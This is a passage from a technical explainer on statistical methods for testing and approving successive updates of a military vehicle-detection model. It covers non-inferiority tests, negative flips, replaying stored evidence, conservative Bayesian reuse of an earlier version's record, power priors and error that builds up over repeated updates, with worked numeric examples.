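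For a monthly update, the army may not need to show that B is better, only that it isn't much worse, which it can do with a non-inferiority test. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) describes the procedure. Testers first choose a margin, the largest loss they would accept. They then assume that the new version is worse than the old one by at least that margin, and reject this assumption only if the lower confidence limit of the difference is above minus the margin. With a margin of 2 points, B passes because the lower limit of −0.9 is above −2.

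Testers have to justify the margin and choose it before they see the results. The army can defend a margin of 2 points because A's measured rate is 3 points above the requirement, although repeated losses of that size could add up over many updates. B would fail on the same data if the margin were half a point. With 2 points, even a version that found one vehicle fewer than A would have passed, provided it disagreed with A about as often as B did.

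Grouping makes this test less precise, just as it does a single score. If each image contains ten vehicles and the differences for vehicles in the same image have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error rises to 1.6 points. The lower limit then falls to −2.1, so B fails the test.

The result applies only to B, not to the developer's training method. *BRIDGE* (2026), which proposes a rule for accepting or rejecting updates, notes that McNemar's test compares two models that are already trained. To compare two training methods, engineers have to train several models with each, because a single model may do well only because of its random seed. The paper also discusses updates that developers choose from many candidates. A developer who trains 20 models and submits the one that did best on the test set will usually appear to have made an improvement, even if all 20 are equally good. The army's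 withheld test set prevents this as long as the developer never learns the results on it.

### When particular flips matter more than the average

The 40 vehicles that A found and B misses are negative flips. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, argued that reducing negative flips can matter as much as reducing overall error. Sources calculate the negative flip rate in two ways. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) divides by all cases, which gives 40/1,000, or 4.0%, for version B. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, divide by the cases that the old version got right, which gives 40/930, or 4.3%. The gap between the two rates is much wider if the old version was often wrong.

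The non-inferiority test limits only the net loss, so B passes with these 40 flips and would also pass with 400 losses and 410 gains if the test set were large enough. Whether the army should care about individual losses depends on which vehicles B newly gets wrong.

Suppose 35 of the 40 lost vehicles are in forest, while 30 of the 50 gains are in desert:

| | Desert (800 vehicles) | Forest (200 vehicles) | Test mix | Region with 70% forest |
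|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 96.0% | 81.0% | 93.0% | 85.5% |
| Version B | 99.1% | 73.5% | 94.0% | 81.2% |

B is better than A on the test's mix but more than 4 points worse in the forested region. The 7.5-point drop in forest has a 95% interval from −14.7 to −0.3, so it is probably real. An army about to deploy to the forested region should keep A.

Flips also matter more if some errors are much more serious than others. If A recognised an ambulance and B reports it as a military vehicle, correctly recognising more trucks does not make up for that, however many there are. Flips also matter more if operators have learned where the old version is reliable, or if the system meets the same case repeatedly. With a camera that watches one road junction, a single flip will recur every day. If none of these conditions applies, it is reasonable to let gains offset losses, and a rule against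 every negative flip would block most useful updates.

When a system's answers vary from run to run, testers first have to find out which flips the update caused. If a model gets a question right half the time, comparing one run with another will show a negative flip a quarter of the time, even without an update. Cacioli compared single runs with ten repeated runs for the Llama update. Single runs at temperature zero missed 42% of the changes found in the repeated runs, and 25% of the flips they showed did not count as changes in the repeated runs. Agents that work through long tasks also need repeated runs, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran each of six coding agents ten times to measure how much their results vary.

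### Choosing which tests to repeat

A regression test is a test that engineers repeat after an update to check whether anything that worked has stopped working. Choosing which tests to repeat hardly matters when they use stored images with known answers, because a computer can run all of them overnight. Under the manual, test organisations should automate regression testing as far as possible. Budgets limit how many tests engineers can repeat when each one needs a flight, a crew or a person to label new images.

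For new images, the easiest first step is to run both versions and see where they disagree. Software engineers call this differential testing. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) recommends it when nobody knows the right answer in advance.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses how often two versions disagree to limit how far apart their error rates can be. When two versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so their error rates cannot differ by more than the share of cases on which they disagree. If a compressed copy of version A is tested on enough new cases to be confident that it disagrees with the original on fewer than 2% of them, its error rate is within 2 percentage points of the original's, and nobody has to label any cases. Versions A and B disagree on 9% of vehicles,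 which is too many to compare them without labels, but people need to label only a sample of the disagreements.

Balachandran tested the method on 785 pairs of old and new models. It approved 56% of the harmless updates without any labels. When it needed labels, it typically used 327, compared with 2,906 for a random sample. The number of labels needed grows with the square of the disagreement rate, so small updates need especially few. Testers may also check results as they come in and stop when the evidence is sufficient, which would invalidate an ordinary test.

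The guarantee covers only the difference between the versions. If both versions fail in snow, they agree, and the update passes. The guarantee also assumes that an answer is either right or wrong given the true label, so it does not cover cases where a judge rates long pieces of text.

For tests that need a live trial, testers would like to predict which old successes will turn into failures, or "flip". Sheng and Lu tested possible predictors on six language model updates and six benchmarks. On multiple-choice questions from one benchmark, ranking cases from the old model's lowest confidence to its highest put a random flip ahead of a random non-flip 74% to 84% of the time in five of the updates. On a set of programming tasks, it did so only 44% to 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The new model's confidence predicted flips best on multiple-choice questions, while measures of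 how far the update had shifted the model's probabilities helped more often with programming and harder mathematics. No measure was best in every case, and combining several rarely helped.

The tested models were small, and some of the programming results rest on 10 to 17 flips. Still, choosing regression tests by confidence alone would be a considerable risk. Lists of flips from another product do not help much either, since the questions that changed for Llama in Cacioli's study were almost unrelated to those that changed for Qwen.

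An army with money for 100 live retests of version B might therefore start with cases where failure would have unacceptable consequences, such as ambulances near military vehicles, regardless of any prediction. Most of the remaining tests could recreate situations in which A and B disagree on stored images, or in which either has low confidence. The army should also pick perhaps 20 cases at random from A's earlier successes, to catch failures that nobody expected. If 4% of those successes have become failures under B, a random sample of 20 has only a 56% chance of including at least one, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 75 cases. But only the random cases in this plan let testers estimate an overall flip rate without further weighting.

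### Replaying stored evidence

Another way to save money is to store the inputs from the old version's test and give them to the new version. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* with AI models that operate desktop software. Such a model can use a visual skill to click the right button on a crowded screen. The skill is a small program that has the model choose part of the screenshot, enlarges that part and then prompts the model to choose where to click. A skill can help one model and hurt another, so after each change of model someone has to decide whether to keep the skill or suspend it and let the model click directly.

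A skill's gain is the model's accuracy with the skill minus its accuracy without it. Measuring the gain from scratch for a new model takes two to four requests per task for each skill. Replay takes only one, because the new model receives the enlarged views that the old model chose and only has to decide where to click. However, the new model might have chosen different views, and replay doesn't test how it would have performed with them.

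The researchers therefore corrected the replay results with a few fresh runs. They sorted the tasks into groups, mainly by whether the replayed click agreed with the new model's own direct click and whether it had moved away from the old model's click. They then ran the whole skill on a sample from each group and estimated

gain = replay accuracy + Σ (group's share of tasks × average of fresh result minus replay result in the group) − accuracy without the skill.

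Suppose the new model gets 80 of 100 tasks right without the skill and 84 right in replay, which suggests a gain of 4 points. The clicks agree in 80 of the 100 tasks, and ten fresh runs of those tasks do no better than replay on average. In the other 20, ten fresh runs get three more right than replay did on the same tasks. The correction is 20% × 0.3, or 6 points, which raises the estimated gain to 10 points. This is a form of prediction-powered inference, which combines many easily made predictions with a few measurements that take more effort. The army used the same logic when it corrected its simulator with 200 live flights.

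The experiment covered two changes between three Claude models from Anthropic, from Haiku to Sonnet and from Sonnet to Opus. The researchers ran four skills, plus a fifth adapted from earlier work, on two collections of screenshots. They used 96 tasks from one collection and 48 from the other to decide which skills to keep and which to suspend. They froze these decisions before testing them on 144 and 96 tasks from applications they had held back.

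On ScreenSpot-Pro, a collection of professional software, every skill improved results by 10.4 to 17.7 points. On UI-Vision, a collection of open-source software, the same skills either made no difference or made results worse by up to 10.4 points. Averaged over the skills, replay was close to the fresh results in the 71% to 89% of tasks where the clicks agreed and had not moved. It failed mainly where none of the old model's enlarged views contained the button. In those tasks, replay was right at most 9% of the time, while the new model using the skill afresh was right 21% to 45% of the time.

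The correction showed no clear benefit. In the planned comparison, which gave each method the same number of fresh runs, it beat two simpler corrections in seven of eight tests. But all 16 intervals for its advantage over its competitors included zero once they accounted for the chance selection of tasks. Plain replay, which used no fresh runs, led to decisions at least as good as those from every method that re-estimated each skill with a limited number of fresh runs. On UI-Vision, replay used 192 requests per skill, compared with about 350 for a full retest. Keeping the old decisions gave the best possible result in three of the four combinations of collection and model change.

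These comparisons have a serious limitation, which the researchers acknowledge. When the model changed, no skill detectably went from helping to hurting, or from hurting to helping. The data therefore contain no example of what recertification is meant to catch, a skill that used to help and now hurts. A method that never retests anything will look excellent under these conditions, so the study gives no grounds for skipping retests. The models also came from one company, and both changes were to a larger model, so a change of supplier or an ordinary update might turn out differently.

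The results on where replay fails are more useful to the army. If the aircraft flies a fixed route with a fixed camera, version B would have received the same images as A, so replaying them shows what B would have reported. But if the aircraft turns to look more closely at whatever the detector reports, the stored images depend on what A reported. They include no close-ups of vehicles that A missed and B would have reported, and the army can get those only by flying B.

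## Reusing evidence from an earlier version

Flying version B costs money, so the army would like to use version A's flights as evidence about version B. It would hardly need to do this if the test used stored pictures, because repeating the test would cost so little. Suppose the detector must report an ambulance as a military vehicle in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials, where a trial is one pass over an ambulance by an aircraft carrying the complete system. Before the developer released version B, version A made 2,995 passes without a mistake, which is enough for 95% confidence that it met the requirement, by the formula for failure-free trials.

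The army could count all of A's passes as evidence about B. This requires no new tests, and it works as long as B is as good as A. But if B misreads one ambulance in 100, it will make about ten mistakes in its first 1,000 encounters, when A's test record led the army to expect no more than one. The army could instead discard A's passes and start again. With a new version every month, that takes almost 36,000 passes a year. If the army can't run that many tests, it will probably stop updating. But Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments for Britain's defence research laboratory, note that keeping an old version can be more dangerous than replacing it, for example if someone has found a critical flaw in it.

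*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes current practice as implicitly all-or-nothing. Regulators have principles that lie between these extremes. American rules include a test of whether a new medical device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one, and European railway rules include a test of whether a new system is "globally at least equivalent". Neither principle specifies how much weight to give a belief in equivalence once new test results come in.

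### Starting from a belief that someone can defend

Bayesian inference combines an assessor's beliefs with test results. The assessor describes the unknown failure rate with a probability distribution, the prior, and updates it with the results to get the posterior. But a record without failures contains little information, so the posterior depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can justify.

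Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for much less. In the version that Zhao and colleagues developed for self-driving cars, the main input is a single belief:

Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ

Here X is the unknown failure rate, ε is the engineers' goal for it, and θ is the assessor's confidence, before the test, that the system meets that goal. Infinitely many priors fit this statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence that X is within the required limit p.

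For a record of n trials without failure, the worst prior puts all its probability on two points. It puts θ on a failure rate of exactly ε and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above p. If the system is good, it is only just as good as the goal, so a clean record is as weak a sign of quality as the stated belief allows. If the system is bad, it only just misses the requirement, so it has the best possible chance of a clean record anyway. Bayes' theorem then gives the minimum confidence:

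Pr(X ≤ p after n failure-free trials) = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the army's assessor is 80% confident that version A misreads at most one ambulance in 10,000, and the required limit is one in 1,000. The probability of 1,730 passes without a mistake is 0.841 if the error rate is one in 10,000 and 0.177 if it is one in 1,000. Weighting these by the assessor's prior belief gives 0.8 × 0.841 = 0.673 and 0.2 × 0.177 = 0.035. The first is 95% of the total, so about 1,730 passes without a mistake are enough, compared with 2,995 without the prior belief.

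| Prior confidence that A meets the 1-in-10,000 goal | Failure-free passes needed for 95% confidence in the 1-in-1,000 limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | none |

An assessor with less than about 56% prior confidence needs more passes than the ordinary formula gives. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show that a car is as safe as a human driver. An assessor who was already 90% sure that the car was a hundred times safer than a human driver would need 69 million miles, while one who was only 10% sure would need 476 million.

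The result in the last row of the table depends entirely on the belief, so θ needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems, checked in a similar way, turned out to have no serious faults. They expect the strongest support to come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops the car. The army's detector has no such backup, and an 80% belief that it meets a goal ten times stricter than the requirement would be bold.

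Also, a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that the worst prior is a belief the assessor can't rule out, rather than one the assessor holds, and that it changes with the evidence, the statistical model and the question. For example, the prior that minimises confidence in a limit on the failure rate doesn't maximise the expected failure rate, so an assessor who reuses it to estimate the expected failure rate gets an answer that is too optimistic.

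### From version A to version B

Let Y be version B's failure rate. The assessor now adds a second belief, that B is probably no worse than A:

Pr(Y ≤ X) = φ

The worst prior for the pair has three points:

| Possibility | Probability | A's failure rate | B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both meet the goal | φ + θ − 1 | ε | ε |
| Both just miss the requirement | 1 − θ | just above p | just above p |
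| A is almost perfect, B just misses the requirement | 1 − φ | close to 0 | just above p |

A long clean record for A makes it unlikely that both versions miss the requirement. It does nothing to exclude an almost perfect A followed by a bad B, since an almost perfect A would have passed any number of trials. After a clean passes by A and b by B, the minimum confidence that B meets the requirement is

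(φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)ᵃ⁺ᵇ / [(φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)ᵃ⁺ᵇ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ᵃ⁺ᵇ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ᵇ]

if A's best possible failure rate is practically zero. The formula applies only if φ and θ add up to more than 1. Otherwise the minimum is zero, however long the record. With the same 80% belief about A, the army would need these numbers of passes by B:

| Clean passes by A | B's passes if φ = 90% | B's passes if φ = 99% |
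|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,330 | 1,800 |
| 1,730 | 1,640 | 290 |
| 2,995 | 1,550 | none |
| 10,000 | 2,220 | none |
| 20,000 | 3,330 | 640 |

At 99%, A's 2,995 passes are also enough for B. At 90%, B still needs about 1,550 passes, only slightly fewer than the 1,730 it would need if the assessor ignored A and held the same 80% belief about B.

In the published example for cars, version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor was 90% confident beforehand that A was a hundred times safer than a human driver. If B is certain to be no worse than A, it needs no further miles to show that it is as safe as a human. If φ is 99%, B needs about 19 million more miles. If φ is 80%, it needs about 170 million. That is far more than A needed, even though the assessor now has A's whole record and thinks B is probably at least as safe.

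B needs more miles than A did, despite the evidence from A, because nobody has stated a 90% belief that B itself meets the engineering goal. B's assessor can rely only on what carries over from A, and is only 80% certain that it does. By the same formula, B would need about 194 million miles if A had never driven, so A's record reduces the requirement by only about 20 million miles. An assessor who can defend the 90% belief for B independently of A should do so, and B would then need 69 million miles regardless of A's record.

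The bottom rows of the ambulance table are also odd because, when φ is 90%, extending A's clean record beyond about 2,900 passes increases the number of passes B needs. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. A system that misreads one ambulance in 10,000 has only a 14% chance of completing 20,000 passes without a mistake, so such a record suggests that A is better than its goal. But a better A also leaves more room for B to be worse than A and miss the requirement. A real assessor would probably respond to such a record by raising the 80% belief, which the formula holds fixed.

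### When the surroundings change and the software does not

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a self-driving car that has operated in a city through autumn and winter. The assessor wants to know whether it is safe enough for spring and summer. The example uses the same numbers as before: a goal of 1 in 10,000, a limit of 1 in 1,000, 80% prior confidence and a φ of 90%. It also gives the new situation its own 80% prior confidence. Here, 1,000 failure-free winter trials replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 summer trials, adding 1,000 winter trials raises the guaranteed confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%. Confidence then levels off, because more winter driving cannot show whether the car performs worse in summer.

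The substitution rate is a useful warning that old evidence may be worth little, but the published confidence figures don't follow from the stated beliefs. With no winter trials, the problem reduces to the one-version formula, which gives 82.7% after 200 trials, not the paper's 84.4%. With 1,000 winter trials, a prior that satisfies all the stated beliefs gives 84.7%, so the paper's 89.9% can't be a minimum. That prior puts 70% probability on a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in both seasons, 10% on a rate just above 1 in 1,000 in both, 10% on a rate near zero in winter and just above 1 in 1,000 in summer, and 10% on certain failure in winter and a rate of 1 in 10,000 in summer. The paper omits its proof, so readers can't tell whether the calculation used a further assumption.

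The choice of 90% for φ has some support in this case. Difficult scenarios, such as wet roads in the dark, make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. If the car fails more often in difficult scenarios, and its failure rate within each kind of scenario stays the same, then summer driving must be safer. The remaining 10% allows for doubt about those conditions, although the exact figure of 90% can't be calculated from the 14% and 9%.

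The software is the same in both seasons, and the researchers leave software updates to future work. An update removes the main reason for their confidence, because retraining the detector may change the failure rate within each kind of scenario.

### Where φ could come from after retraining

The developer's track record is one possible source of evidence that an update is no worse than the version it replaces. If 29 updates in a row were no worse than their predecessors, the army could be 95% confident that at least 90% of such updates are no worse, provided the next one comes from the same process. To be equally confident that at least 99% are no worse, it would need 299 in a row, or about 25 years of monthly releases. Somebody would also have to be able to tell whether each update was worse at recognising ambulances, which means detecting a difference between very small failure rates.

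A paired comparison on stored images is quicker. Version B found 50 vehicles that A missed and missed 40 that A found. An assessor with no earlier opinion would conclude that B is about 85% likely to be at least as good as A at finding vehicles on average. But B was worse in forest, and the comparison provides no evidence about ambulances, so the assessor can't use 85% as φ for the ambulance requirement. The assessor also can't count the same results twice, once in support of φ and again among B's own trials.

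Zhao and colleagues list some other possibilities, including fast simulated testing before each release, libraries of regression tests, and restrictions on training that keep the model within safety constraints. They regard a sound argument that a learned system improves with every update as "yet to be invented, perhaps infeasible". *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on robots that help to improve themselves, adds that if an evaluator's judgements influenced which update the developer accepted, the evidence behind those judgements can no longer serve as an untouched final evaluation. A library of regression tests that the developer uses every week may therefore support φ less than it appears to.

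The belief that B is "no worse" than A is also hard to justify for a retrained model. Suppose the developer retrains A on the same data with a different random seed. The new version is about as likely to be slightly worse as slightly better, so φ is about 50%, even if the two are practically equivalent. With A's 2,995 clean passes, B then needs about 4,190 under the formula, more than the ordinary formula requires with no prior belief. This is because the worst prior assumes that whenever B is worse than A, A is almost perfect and B misses the requirement. An assessor could often defend a different belief more easily, such as 95% confidence that B's failure rate is at most twice A's, but using it would require a different theorem.

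### Whether old results for a learned component are usable at all

Bloomfield and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference for a single version, but they insist that a claim about one version of the software be supported by tests of that same version. They think using data from earlier versions is likely to be infeasible for learned components, because nobody can explain the models well enough. With ordinary software, an engineer can read what changed between two releases and argue that the rest works as before. A developer who retrains a detector changes all its weights at once and has no list of changes to read.

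One reply is that an explanation isn't always necessary. Balachandran's method puts an upper limit on the gap between two versions' error rates, regardless of why they give the answers they do, so it can apply A's results to a compressed copy. It works for small changes and fairly loose requirements. It can't show that version B meets a requirement of 1 error in 1,000, because B disagrees with A on 9% of vehicles.

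Another reply is that most of the system hasn't changed. The National Academies' *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006) recommends that programmes which build a system in stages spend most of their testing on the new subsystems, if the subsystems' effects on performance are additive. The army can certainly reuse its results for the camera, the aircraft and the radio link, but it has less reason to reuse results for parts that react to the detector. Zhao and colleagues point out that a safety subsystem's success rate depends on which failures it has to catch. The same is true of operators, and a retrained model produces different failures.

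The objection therefore seems right about thorough retraining and rare failures but too strong about small changes. Even where it is right, old results can help the army decide where to test. DOT&E's *Bayesian Methods*, guidance from the Pentagon's operational-test office, calls for testers to do this in every case. If A had trouble with ambulances in deep shadow, B's first passes should include some.

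### After the first failure

All the calculations so far assume no failures. A single failure changes them considerably, and the size of the change depends on the lowest failure rate the system could possibly have, which hardly mattered before. Suppose no detector can misread fewer than one ambulance in a million. If A misreads one ambulance, the worst prior now puts a good A's failure rate at one in a million instead of 1 in 10,000. A mistake is so unlikely at that rate that seeing one is strong evidence of a bad A. The assessor with the 80% belief now needs about 8,470 passes in total, instead of 1,730. If the lowest possible rate were one in a billion, the assessor would need about 15,370. The ordinary formula for one failure requires 4,740.

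Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that the kind of failure matters too. Their example is a self-driving car's monitor, which decides whether to intervene and can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. Many logs record only that the monitor failed. As long as there are no failures, assessors need exactly the same number of trials whether or not their logs distinguish the two kinds of failure.

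After one failure, the two assessors can need very different amounts of further testing. In an extreme case, the engineering goal is about one failure in nine billion decisions, and the monitor fails for the first time after some 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the type of failure then needs about ten trillion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as one who doesn't. If the assessor cannot set a lower limit on the rate of each type separately, no amount of further testing is enough. The reasoning is the same as in the ambulance example. A good monitor might be one that practically never misses a danger, so a single missed danger is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. An assessor who knows only that there was one failure cannot take this into account and reaches too favourable an answer, despite using a method designed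 to be cautious.

When the types are unknown, the researchers recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest. It is better to record the types. For each decision, their model log includes the configuration version, the inputs, the driving conditions and a later judgement of what the right decision would have been. An army that wants to reuse A's record needs all of these, because it can't know in advance which of A's failures will matter for B. The results hold only between significant updates.

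### Discounting old data by a weight

Statisticians more often reuse old data with a power prior. They raise the likelihood of the old data to a power w between 0 and 1, which for simple counts means multiplying the numbers of old trials and failures by w. At w = 0 they discard the old data, at w = 1 they pool it fully with the new data, and at w = 0.2 they count a thousand old trials as 200.

Defence testers face this choice even when nobody retrains anything, because they have a long developmental test and a short operational one. Dickinson, Freeman and colleagues, in *Statistical Methods for Combining Information*, describe the Stryker, an armoured vehicle the US Army tested in 2003. The Army required an average of at least 1,000 miles between system aborts, which are failures that put a vehicle out of service. In the developmental test, the vehicles drove 192,793 miles with 131 aborts,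 or 1,472 miles per abort. In the two-week operational test, with typical soldiers, they drove 66,749 miles with 68 aborts, or 982 miles per abort (95% interval 774 to 1,264). The Pentagon's reliability analyses used only the operational data.

The published totals are enough to work out what a power prior would do:

estimate = (66,749 + w × 192,793) / (68 + w × 131)

| Weight on developmental data | Estimated miles per abort | Probability that the true average is at least 1,000 |
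|---|---|---|
| 0 | 982 | 46% |
| 10% | 1,061 | 72% |
| 20% | 1,118 | 87% |
| 50% | 1,222 | 99% |
| 100% | 1,304 | over 99.9% |

The last column assumes a constant failure rate and a starting prior with almost no information. Giving the earlier data a weight of just over 2% is enough to lift the estimate above the requirement, so anyone who can choose the weight after seeing the results can determine whether the estimate meets the requirement. DOT&E asks programmes to state in the test plan which earlier data they will use and how. It also asks them to weight those data by relevance and to avoid priors so strong that operational results can hardly change them.

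Some methods estimate how much weight to give the earlier data from how well it agrees with the new data. Judgement is still needed, because the weight depends on the method. *Normalized Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) gives an example about a test that predicts premature birth, in which one variant used 4.4% of the outside data on average and another used 21.6%.

Giving earlier data a low weight also doesn't correct any bias in them. Dickinson and colleagues note that vehicles typically lose 20% to 50% of their reliability in operational tests because of how soldiers use them, and the Stryker lost a third. A power prior reduces the influence of the developmental miles but still treats them as a fair sample of operational driving. Dickinson and colleagues instead include test phase and vehicle type in the statistical model as factors that affect reliability. The developmental data then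 help to show how the vehicle types compare, and the operational data determine the estimated level of operational reliability.

Reusing earlier evidence helps most where operational data are scarce. The commander's vehicle had one abort in 8,494 operational miles, which gives an interval from 1,525 to 335,495 miles per abort. In the developmental test, it averaged less than 2,200 miles per abort. If its reliability fell by a third in operational testing, as it did for the other vehicles, it would average about 1,500 miles per abort, so having only one abort in 8,494 miles was probably luck.

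The army could treat the versions of its detector the same way, but the model assumes that moving from one phase to the other changes every type of vehicle by the same factor. Version B improved in desert but got worse in forest, and a model with one common factor would have hidden that difference, which was the most important result. In *A Comparison of Bayesian Methods for Integrated Test and Evaluation*, Krometis, Provost and colleagues (2025) tried several methods on the Stryker data and measured how much each assumption affected the estimates. They think the methods are promising, but stress that defensible results depend on assumptions that testers can justify.

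Power priors and conservative Bayesian inference differ most when the old record is very long. With a power prior weighted at 20%, 20,000 clean passes by A count as 4,000, so B would meet the ambulance requirement without any test flights of its own. With conservative inference and a φ of 90%, B would still need 3,330 passes. Testers who use a power prior for rare failures should at least cap the number of old trials it can contribute.

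### Extrapolating a trend

Engineers who have tested many versions may want to extrapolate from the trend in failures. Reliability-growth models do this for systems that improve as developers find and repair faults. In a common form, the expected number of failures after t trials is λtᵝ, where a β below 1 means that failures are becoming rarer. Suppose successive versions of the detector misread 20 ambulances in 10,000 passes, most of them early on, and β is 0.5. The average failure rate is 1 in 500, but the model's estimate of the current rate is β times that, or 1 in 1,000, because it accounts for the improvement from repairs.

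That credit makes sense if each repair removes one fault and changes nothing else. Retraining doesn't guarantee this. If the latest version misreads one ambulance in 100, the model's estimate will still be about 1 in 1,000 on the day of release, and there will be no evidence against it until the next failure, about 100 passes later on average. This is Zhao and colleagues' main objection. A downward trend in failures doesn't mean every update is an improvement, and the decision to field a version depends on the latest update alone.

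The data behind such trends are often poor as well. Developers of self-driving cars report disengagements, when a human driver takes over. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the best reported rate in California fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. Safer software could explain this, but so could easier roads, drivers trusting the car more, or companies leaving out takeovers they considered unnecessary. Better software can also make drivers less alert, so they may miss the dangerous situations that remain.

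Growth models are still useful for planning. Zhao and some of the same colleagues fitted them to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and forecast later disengagements well enough to plan further road tests. The researchers would also accept a growth model as a source of the prior belief in conservative Bayesian inference, provided that its forecasts had proved reliable at the confidence level the assessor wants. A developer who releases one version a month has only 12 forecasts to check after a year. If the model's "99% confident" forecasts were right only 90% of the time, there would still be a 28% chance that all 12 were right.

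## Errors that build up over a series of updates

Suppose the army updates its detector monthly, and replaces the version in service only if a non-inferiority test shows that the new version's detection rate is at most 2 percentage points lower. A version that falls short by more than that has at most a 5% chance of passing. This rule is sensible for one update, but the detector can become much worse over twelve updates that all follow it.

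### Small losses that add up

If every version is 2 points worse than the one before, twelve updates take the detector from 93% to 69%. A decline that large is unlikely, because a version that is exactly 2 points worse passes only 5% of the time. Smaller losses are the more realistic danger, and more of them pass when the test set is bigger. If successive versions disagree on 9% of vehicles, as A and B do, a version that is 1 point worse has about a 28% chance of passing a test on 1,000 vehicles and a 95% chance on 10,000. The larger test is working correctly, since a loss of 1 point is within the margin, but twelve such losses would bring the detector down to 81%, well below the army's requirement.

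Drug researchers call this bio-creep. One trial shows that drug B is not much worse than drug A, a later trial shows that C is not much worse than B, and nobody compares C with A. *A victim of its own progress*, an article about migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin partly on the trials that compared the original drug with a placebo.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied the problem in software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed letting manufacturers update medical AI under a plan approved in advance. The paper simulated updates to a diagnostic model and measured its sensitivity, the share of sick people it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than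 5 percentage points.

In one simulation, every proposed version lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the two measures took turns. Each step was acceptable, but any two steps in a row left the model worse on both. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. The table shows the specificity of the last approved version (sensitivity was almost the same):

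| Policy | Proposals that get steadily worse | Proposals that improve, then fall and rise |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | no better than guessing | 71.2% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 78.1% | 79.9% |

Comparing each proposed update only with the last approved version let the model lose about 7 points over roughly nine approved updates. Comparing proposals with the first version prevented this decline but worked badly in the second simulation because the first version was poor. Once the model had improved to about 80%, it could get much worse and still beat the first version. Comparing each proposal with every approved version avoided both problems.

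If the army keeps version A as a fixed reference with a margin of 2 points, any version that scores below 91% on the same mix is unacceptable, however many updates came before it. But if version F reaches 97%, version G could still be accepted at 91%. Requiring G to score no more than 2 points below any approved version, including F, would prevent that.

The amount of bio-creep depends on the updates developers submit. When they retrain a model on a growing collection of good data, most updates are improvements, and cautious approval lowers performance. In Feng and colleagues' simulation of this case, approving every update gave an average specificity of 93% over the whole period, compared with 86% when each new version had to pass a comparison with every previously approved version.

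Drug trials also suggest that creep is not inevitable. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, collected results from 63 registered trials and found that the new treatments were better than the standard ones on average. The margins alone would not have ensured this. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins of 174 trials. Assuming that 69% of the treatments entering trials were worse than the standard, they calculated that in the median trial, a treatment that passed would still have a 56% chance of being worse than the standard. Drug companies presumably submitted better treatments than this assumption implies. An army that knows less about its developer's habits should keep the fixed reference, especially since running version A again on stored images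 takes very few resources.

### False approvals that add up

If each decision has a 5% chance of approving an unacceptable version, the chance of at least one false approval grows over a series of updates. If all twelve versions in a year are unacceptable and the decisions are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If only three are unacceptable, it is 14%. When the army compares each version only with the previous one, a single false approval also lowers the standard for every later version.

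The army can instead set an error budget, for example a 5% chance of any false approval in a year, and divide it among the updates. Twelve equal shares are 0.42% each. This keeps the total chance at or below 5% whether or not the decisions are independent. Each test must then be larger. Suppose the testers want an 80% chance of approving a version exactly as good as the reference. With a 2-point margin and 9% disagreement between versions, they need about 1,400 vehicles for a test with a 5% chance of false approval and about 2,700 for one with a 0.42% chance.

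Equal shares waste part of the budget if most updates are good. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022), a paper with several FDA co-authors, uses a method called alpha-recycling, in which an approved update passes its share on to later ones. In the extreme case, the army puts the whole 5% on January's version and passes it on after each approval. The army then tests every version at 5%, yet the chance of any false approval during the year is still at most 5%. This is because the first unacceptable version has at most a 5% chance of passing, and if it fails, the budget is gone and the army can approve nothing more that year. An army that expects an occasional failure would hold back part of the budget.

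In a simulation with 15 updates and a test set of 800 cases, equal shares approved an average of two updates, simple recycling approved 4.5, and the best variant approved 5.5. The best variant also used the fact that tests of successive versions are far from independent, because the versions make similar errors.

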